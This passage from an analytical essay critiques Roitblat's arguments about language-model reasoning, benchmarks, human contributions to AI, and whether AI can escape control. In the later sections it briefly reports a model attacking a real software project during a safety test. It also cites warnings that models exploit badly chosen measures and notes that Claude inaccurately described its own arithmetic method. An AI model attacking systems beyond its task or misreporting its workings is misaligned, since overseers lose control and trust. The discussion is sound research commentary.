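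Models have also improved a great deal since then. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's judgment, not a controlled test of altered riddles, so it doesn't show how often familiar wording still misleads current models.

### Looking inside a model

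Roitblat often says that we already know how language models work because people built them. The designers do know the architecture and the training method. But training sets billions of numbers, and researchers have to discover how these produce a particular answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports one such search in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features affect one another. They could then change a feature and see whether the answer changed.

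In one example, researchers found that a language model added 36 and 59 using two main paths in parallel. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, these gave 95.

Roitblat used addition as evidence that language models memorize. Smaller models often get only some of the digits right, such as answering 576 instead of 579 for 123 + 456, and larger models get more of them right. People using the method taught in school would make different mistakes, so he suggested that larger models had simply seen more examples. Anthropic's results partly support him. Claude did not use the school method, and it had memorized the sums of single digits, as people do. But it combined those sums with an estimate to work out the answer, which is more than paraphrasing.

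The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that weren't arithmetic exercises. In one, Claude had to complete the date of an article in volume 36 of a journal. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the correct year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. A memorized answer to "36 + 59" would not explain this.

Two other experiments bear on Roitblat's claim that language models have only one level of representation, the statistical relations between pieces of text. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then reached Austin. After they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered Sacramento. They also asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were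 active in each, and Claude translated the result into the language of the question. These features are not tied to particular words, so they form a further level of representation, and they affect the answer.

The mechanisms that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude are much simpler than the small theories Roitblat has in mind. A feature for Texas can connect Dallas to Austin, but that doesn't amount to understanding what a state is. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the patterns it finds may be artifacts of its tools. One result supports Roitblat's caution about taking a model's output at face value. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the 1, but they had seen it use a different method.

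### Unfamiliar games and real work

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, has since replaced the grid puzzles with games that are harder to prepare for. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both models are from earlier in 2026.

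OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the written notes it chooses to keep. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but with both setups at the maximum, the scores are still 62.7% and 98.6%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings like these fair if they are available to all users and weren't developed for the test. A low score can therefore be as ambiguous as a high one, since a model may fail to work out the rules or fail to keep track of what it has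 found.

Astra's results are strong evidence against the idea that models only paraphrase. It was scored on games that ARC Prize does not publish, so it had no answers to memorize. In the setup that preserves its reasoning, Astra at the maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. It also invented a compact notation to record the rules and plan its moves. OpenAI could have trained it on the public games in the same format, but it would still have had to work out the rules of the new ones.

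The results don't refute Roitblat's other claim, that no set of benchmarks can establish general intelligence. ARC Prize agrees that a near-perfect score on its games would not prove general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals. ARC Prize's *Results* also shows that success on one test can carry over poorly to another. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the original grid puzzles and 0.42% on the games, and a DeepSeek model scored 94.5% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games. The setup may account for part of the difference.

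The research institute Epoch AI has compared how well models and people do its own work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models averaged 65%, and they give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on real work. For example, benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for a particular test, much as schools prepare students for the SAT.

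Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

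This is good evidence for Roitblat's view that benchmarks can't measure generality. The reuse of existing ideas also fits his claim that models struggle to frame problems for themselves. It is much weaker evidence that models don't reason, because many people who can reason would also fail to meet Epoch's standard.

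## What people contribute to AI's success, and why Roitblat expects no runaway machine

Even when a model reasons well, people may have done much of the work in advance. Roitblat calls what they supply "anthropogenic debt". In his February 2025 essay, he argues that a model is neither autonomous nor generally intelligent until it can supply all of this for itself. He also uses the idea to argue that today's AI can't escape human control.

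### Who supplies what

In Domingos's formula for machine learning, the representation determines which models a program could learn, the evaluation scores them, and the optimization searches for one that scores well. In a language model, the representation includes the tokens and the layout of the network. The evaluation is the error in predicting the next token, and the optimization is gradient descent.

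Roitblat also lists what people and machines each contribute when a language model solves a problem. The 17 entries for people include the number and types of network layers, the context size (how much text the model can take in at once), the training data, the training task and the feedback from human raters. People also select the problem and write the prompt. The machine's only entry is adjusting the parameters through gradient descent, and even there people choose the optimization method. Roitblat compares the model to a runner who drives almost to the end of a marathon and walks the last few feet.

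The number of entries doesn't measure how much each one matters. Context size is a single number that a designer can type in, while training sets billions of numbers that nobody knows how to choose by hand. Before training, a model with all the designers' choices produces gibberish. The result depends on design and training together, so people's share of it can't be separated out, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. It is more useful to ask what happens when people supply less.

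### Bongard problems with and without help

Roitblat's most detailed example is Kharagorgiev's attempt at Bongard problems, in which the solver has to say what distinguishes six drawings from six others. In *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, Kharagorgiev (2018) saw two obstacles, that twelve drawings are far too few to train a network and that the answer has to be a sentence. He got around the shortage of drawings by training the network on computer-generated shapes, after which it could describe any Bongard drawing by 1,050 yes-or-no features.

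He avoided the second obstacle by not asking for a sentence. For each problem, he set aside one drawing from each side. A simple program looked for features that all five remaining drawings on one side had and all five on the other lacked. It kept only those that also differed between the two set-aside drawings, because he knew they came from opposite sides. It then used the first such feature to decide which side each set-aside drawing belonged to.

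The program found a usable feature for 47 of 232 problems and placed the drawings correctly in 41 of those, where guessing would be right about half the time. It never stated a rule. For a problem that people solve by saying "triangles on the left, quadrilaterals on the right", it gave only feature 731. Roitblat says the intelligence came largely from Kharagorgiev, and he is right that Kharagorgiev supplied the framing. But he gives the network too much credit when he says the simplified task was easy enough for it to "master", since the program found no answer for four problems out of five.

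Later models need much less of this help. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from early 2025, could state the rules in words. An answer counted only if two human raters accepted it. Claude solved 44 of 99 problems. People in an earlier study averaged 47, and the best five averaged about 63. When the researchers added a system that wrote small programs to check proposed rules, Claude solved 51. Nobody had reduced the problems to a choice between two drawings or given Claude a fixed list of shapes.

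Claude may have remembered some of the answers, since Bongard published the problems in 1970 and solutions are on the web. The researchers checked for this by swapping the two sides of each problem, which made almost no difference. But they used an easier task for that check, in which the model already had the rule and only had to sort drawings, so the result is weak evidence about whether Claude remembered rules when it had to state them.

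### Help hidden in the input

Sometimes the human contribution is harder to see, as Lachter and Bever complained about the past-tense network. Roitblat takes his term "TRICS" from their critique. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, had presented the network as an alternative to the standard view that children learn past tenses by learning rules. If a network could learn past tenses without rules, perhaps children could too.

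The regular ending shows why the input code mattered. People spell it "-ed" but pronounce it as a *t* in "walked", a *d* in "jogged" and an extra syllable in "patted". The pronunciation depends on the verb's last sound, especially on whether the vocal cords vibrate when someone says it. The network's input code marked such features, but Lachter and Bever objected that children have to work them out for themselves.

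MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, answered the critics with a revised model of verb learning. As their title suggests, a fault in one network's design doesn't refute the idea behind it. Researchers can test whether a network succeeds because of its input code by changing the code and seeing whether the network still succeeds.

In *State of thought on GenAI*, Roitblat makes the same complaint about a trial of medical diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly split 50 American physicians into two equal groups. Both groups could use their normal references, such as Google, and one could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been made public. For each case they named three possible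 diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times, and its median score was 92%.

Roitblat objects that the researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt over several rounds, whereas the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes without any training. He says the groups therefore differed in "the quality of the prompt, not the quality of the model". Goh and colleagues also suggest that the prompt may explain the gap. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test this explanation or the alternatives. For example, physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that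 contradicted their first impression. One way to test the prompt's effect would have been to give the physicians the prepared prompt. That prompt had the same wording for every case, so it can't have given away a diagnosis.

People made a larger contribution by preparing the cases. Clinicians had already questioned the patients, collected the data and written the summaries, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the trial didn't test those skills. Roitblat quotes Sumant Ranji's commentary on another study that removed some of this help. In that study, models received real patients' information step by step and could request more tests. They did significantly worse than physicians on all but the simplest diagnoses, and often failed to request the right tests.

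Newer models have done better with real patients' cases. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90% on the main diagnosis for 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital, compared with 86% for ChatGPT-4o and 77.5% for junior physicians. However, the study used past cases, for which hospital staff had already gathered the information. It shows that models can interpret a patient's record well, but not that they can decide what should go into it.

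### From dependence to safety

Roitblat infers from this dependence that current AI is not dangerous in the way many people fear. Models that depend on people to this extent, he writes, "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". His reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A machine that escapes human control must be autonomous.
2. An autonomous machine must create its own representations and evaluations, including its goals.
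3. Current models create neither.
4. So current models cannot escape human control, and fears that they will are misplaced.

One warning Roitblat has in mind is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which hundreds of people signed and which lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Roitblat's 2025 essay is about current models and leaves future risks aside, but his 2020 book discusses them. In the published extract, he writes that AI may change people's jobs but will not end human existence, and that "there will be no robo-apocalypse". In the book's abstract, he calls fears of an imminent "singularity", an explosion of uncontrollable machine intelligence, "completely unfounded".

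### Control and autonomy

People don't meet the standard in the second premise either. Evolution gave them hunger, pain and a wish for company, and teachers gave them numerals and algebra. One of Roitblat's examples of genius is Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein inherited a great deal, including Max Planck's work on how atoms vibrate in fixed steps, but he was still able to contradict the accepted view by proposing that light comes in particles. If autonomy means being able to revise what you inherit, having designers doesn't rule out autonomy in a model.

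People also make most of the contributions on Roitblat's list before a model goes into use. Once the model is trained, nobody has to choose its layers or training data again, so its past dependence on people doesn't keep it under their control.

The first premise is false if autonomy means what the second premise says. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It had only the goals and representations he had written into it, but it copied itself far more often than he had intended and slowed or crashed thousands of machines.

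An AI model can likewise do damage while pursuing a task somebody gave it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that one of Anthropic's models had attacked a real software project during a test but caused no harm.

Roitblat quotes François Chollet's warning that optimizing for a single measure often leads to shortcuts in whatever isn't measured. Many people who worry about losing control of AI imagine this happening with a capable machine that pursues a measure people chose badly. People would still supply the evaluation, as Roitblat says, but that evaluation would cause the problem.

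### Can AI do AI research?

Roitblat's argument is stronger against the singularity, because a machine that kept improving itself would have to do the work of AI researchers. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one.

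Roitblat replies that creating general intelligence is an ill-structured problem, meaning that nobody can list the possible moves or measure how close a design is to the goal. Progress depends on insights. He gives the example of backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter in a multilayer network contributed to an error. Researchers already knew that multilayer networks could solve harder problems than single-layer ones, but they could not train them until someone thought of backpropagation.

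If machines can't have such insights, they can't cause an intelligence explosion on their own. But the same account of progress undermines the confidence Roitblat shows in his book. He says that the timing of the missing discoveries is very hard to predict, that progress may come in jumps, and that general intelligence may be "only a small step" away once the necessary insights have occurred. These views give him little basis for ruling out a jump in the near future.

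Anthropogenic debt supports a better argument that Roitblat doesn't make. If people still had to do a tenth of the work of AI research, measured by the time it takes now, research would go only ten times faster even if machines did the rest instantly. If machines did the rest ten times faster than people, research would take 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the current time, a speed-up of about five times. Any work that only people can do therefore limits how much research can speed up. The limit rises as that work shrinks, and it disappears if machines can do everything.

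The amount of this work that still needs people also matters for the third premise, that current models create no representations or evaluations of their own. The local smoothing proof looks like a counterexample for representations, since the model moved the problem into a space that was not part of the original problem. But a human mathematician had posed the problem, and a program can check a proof. On Epoch AI's research tasks, models reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the most important findings. The third premise is therefore too strong for mathematics, but it may still hold for much of the work a self-improving machine would have to do.

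### Stupidity, credulity and SB 1047

In the 2025 essay, Roitblat says that the foreseeable risk comes from the "stupidity" of AI and from how people may misuse it "in combination with people's credulity". He argues in *State of thought on GenAI* that people tend to mistake fluency for competence because the two often go together in humans. One of his examples is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would take over radiology within five years, so there was no point in training more radiologists. There is now a severe shortage of them. A hospital system that had followed this advice would have suffered from trusting AI too much, without any machine doing anything wrong.

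Trusting AI too little can also do harm. In the diagnosis trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. The researchers think some physicians may have dismissed its correct suggestions, which would mean they trusted it too little. Roitblat's warning is sound for tasks that models do badly, but people also need to recognize which tasks models do well.

He applies his view of the risks to California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. According to a California State Senate press release, developers of the most advanced models would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm. The bill also required a way to shut a model down completely. Roitblat calls it "a bad law" and thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was right to veto it. He doesn't go through its provisions, but objects more generally that fears of AI overpowering people make sense only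 if the models are generally intelligent, and that regulation based on a misunderstanding will be ineffective or harmful.

California Governor Gavin Newsom gave different reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

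Roitblat's objection also doesn't address much of what the bill was for. The press release lists cyberattacks, new biological weapons and risks to critical infrastructure. A person could use a model to cause any of these harms, even if the model had neither general intelligence nor goals of its own. Roitblat is himself concerned about misuse, which is a reason to test the models. If current models are as limited as he believes, they should pass the tests, and the bill's main fault would be its cost.
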